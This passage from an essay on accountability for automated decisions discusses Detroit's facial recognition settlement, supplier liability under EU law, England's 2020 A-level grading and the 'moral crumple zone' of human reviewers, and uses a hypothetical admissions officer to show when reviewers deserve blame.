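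The five people who sign could easily trust one another and review the match in name only, so the information that the forms require is a better safeguard. Examiners must record the quality of the suspect's picture, any changes they made to it, and how many other photographs of the matched person are in the database. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the software picked only one, the other five are a reason to doubt the match. Prosecutors receive the forms whenever they bring charges, so the defence may eventually see them too, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024).

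The settlement also gave the department 180 days to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that had no independent support. Few legal remedies include such a review of past cases. Compensation for Williams would not have helped someone who was convicted on the same kind of evidence and had never heard of his case.

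The policy treats any violation as major misconduct, for which the penalty is dismissal. Officers will take such a severe penalty seriously, but it may also discourage them from reporting a colleague's small mistake. The federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, but only if the parties request it. Searches have since fallen to nine a year, which makes compliance easier to check but gives the new reviewers little practice.

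### What reaches the supplier

A public body can recover money from its supplier if the contract allows it. The supplier may promise a level of accuracy or agree to cover certain claims, but software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at about what the customer paid. A small school district has little power to negotiate. The applicant or suspect is not a party to the contract and usually can't rely on it.

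A supplier hired to process data on a public body's instructions is liable under data protection law only if it departs from those instructions or breaches its own duties. The SCHUFA ruling extends responsibility further, because producing a score can itself count as the decision when the customer relies heavily on it.

From December 2027 the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test accuracy, monitor their products in use and report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights. A provider that finds its system does not comply must fix, disable or withdraw it. These duties could prevent more errors than one victim's claim, but they are owed to regulators, who have to notice a problem before they can act.

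Product liability offers victims a direct claim, though only for some kinds of harm. A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer must pay for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, whether or not it was careless. It can't exclude this liability by contract. If the case is technically complex, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm. A student whom police injured after a false gun alert could try to claim under the directive. An applicant who lost a university place could not, because the directive doesn't cover lost opportunities, discrimination or detention. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

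Suppliers also protect themselves by describing their output as a lead or a recommendation. Clearview AI, whose software searches photographs from the internet, attaches a disclaimer about reliability to its results, according to the ACLU of Ohio. Police in Cleveland still used a Clearview match to get a warrant to search the home of a murder suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert, without telling the judge about the software. The trial judge threw out the evidence, comparing the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. But an appeals court reversed his ruling in September 2025 and sent the case back, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

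Such warnings can be honest and useful. Detroit's police print a similar one on every lead they give their own detectives. But a warning becomes a way of avoiding responsibility when the rest of the product contradicts it. If a company advertises that its tool will cut reading time by 90% but requires staff in the contract to verify every score, the customer can't do that and still save the advertised time. The AI Act takes some account of this, because a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's sales material as well as its instructions. The Act also treats a school as the provider, with the provider's duties, if it buys a tool for giving feedback and uses it to decide admissions.

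### Who left after England's 2020 grades

England lowered students' A-level grades without anyone reviewing individual students, so no reviewer took the blame. Sally Collier, the chief regulator at Ofqual, resigned on 25 August 2020, eight days after the government abandoned the calculated grades. On 26 August the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department, would leave early because the prime minister wanted new civil service leadership there. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed in his post until a reshuffle in September 2021.

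Williamson had told Ofqual in March 2020 to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual chose the method, but any method that met this aim would have lowered a large share of teachers' grades. The two officials who left were responsible for how the plan worked and for warning ministers about it, but it is hard to see why Williamson, who set the aim, had less to answer for. The formula did what Ofqual designed it to do, though the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm".

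Resignations don't correct anyone's grade, and they can end an inquiry before anyone has explained what happened. But politicians can be held responsible for choices that a lawsuit against a reviewer couldn't address, such as whether to limit grade inflation at the expense of individual students. A university's governing board has a similar role. It approves the budget that determines how many people read applications, and it can dismiss the head who set that number too low.

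### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even with little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the system and those who built it.

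One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators relied on the panel and received much of the blame. A reviewer who sees a converted grade on a screen, but not the transcript behind it, is in a similar position.

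Laws that require a person to approve each result may themselves create crumple zones, because someone is always on record as having approved it. Even if the review is nominal, the reviewer serves to take responsibility for the result. Green shares this worry, since agencies and suppliers can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

One argument for holding reviewers responsible is that it gives them a reason to check. Checking is dull and most results are right, so a reviewer who faces no consequences can simply approve everything. If Osorio's allegations are true, it would be too generous to call Kilmer a crumple zone, because he was free to telephone the bank or Osorio, and a call might have prevented the arrest. His department had also told detectives what a match could not prove.

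But personal liability is a crude way to make reviewers check decisions. American cities usually pay the damages that courts award against their officers, so the financial threat is smaller than it appears. Where the threat is real, a reviewer punished only for approving errors can protect herself by rejecting or referring everything, which creates new errors and delays. People also check for other reasons. The call workers in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores, and that study contains no evidence that they did so for fear of being sued.

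Both arguments seem right about different reviewers, and which one applies depends on the reviewer's time, information and authority.

### Forty seconds for each file

Suppose a public university receives 4,000 applications and buys a tool that recommends whom to refuse. One admissions officer checks every file, spending 40 seconds on each. Her screen shows the score, a converted grade average and the recommendation, but not the original transcript. She can't change a result, but she can send doubtful files to her manager, who complains if she sends more than five a day.

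The tool treats a German applicant's average of 1.3 as close to the worst grade, but in Germany 1 is the best. The officer approves the refusal. By the time the applicant discovers the mistake, the course is full.

The officer is a crumple zone here. She saw a low average that looked like any other, and the screen didn't show that it came from a German transcript. Reviewing the files at ten minutes each would have taken about 667 hours, but at 40 seconds each it took 44. The head of admissions chose to save that time, which made the mistake hard to catch. Suppose the tool gets 2% of files wrong, or 80 in all. If the officer catches 44% of them, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with planted errors, she will approve about 45 wrong results while doing her best, and it would be absurd to punish her for each one.

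The reviewer should still have to explain what she saw, because the university needs to know why the check failed. The university should give the applicant the real reason for the decision, offer her the next available place, look for other German applicants with the same problem, and pay for losses she can prove. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, which will presumably point to a clause saying that users must verify all grades. That defence would be weak if the supplier designed the screen that hid the transcript. If anyone deserves a penalty, the head of admissions does, or the board if it knew about the pace and approved it.

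In a different version of this case, the officer has ten minutes for each file, training in foreign grades, and the authority to reverse a refusal without asking anyone. The transcript is on her screen with the German scale printed at the top. The log shows that she closed the file after five seconds, as she did with most of the others that afternoon. The applicant's loss is the same, and the university owes the applicant the same explanation, place and money. But disciplining the officer would be fair, because she had everything she needed and did not look. Excusing her as a victim of the system would also be unfair to colleagues who read their files.

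The university should discipline an admissions officer who closes files unread, whether or not any of them contained a mistake. If it punished only bad outcomes, an officer who skipped 500 files that happened to contain no mistakes would go unpunished, while one who read a transcript carefully but misunderstood an unusual grading scale would be disciplined. A manager can check a random sample of the log for files closed unread without waiting for a complaint.

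Many real reviewers fall between these two versions of the officer. She might have only 40 seconds but see "1.3, Germany" on her screen and know what it means. If she approved the refusal anyway because she had already sent five files that day, she deserves some of the blame, and the manager who set the limit deserves more.
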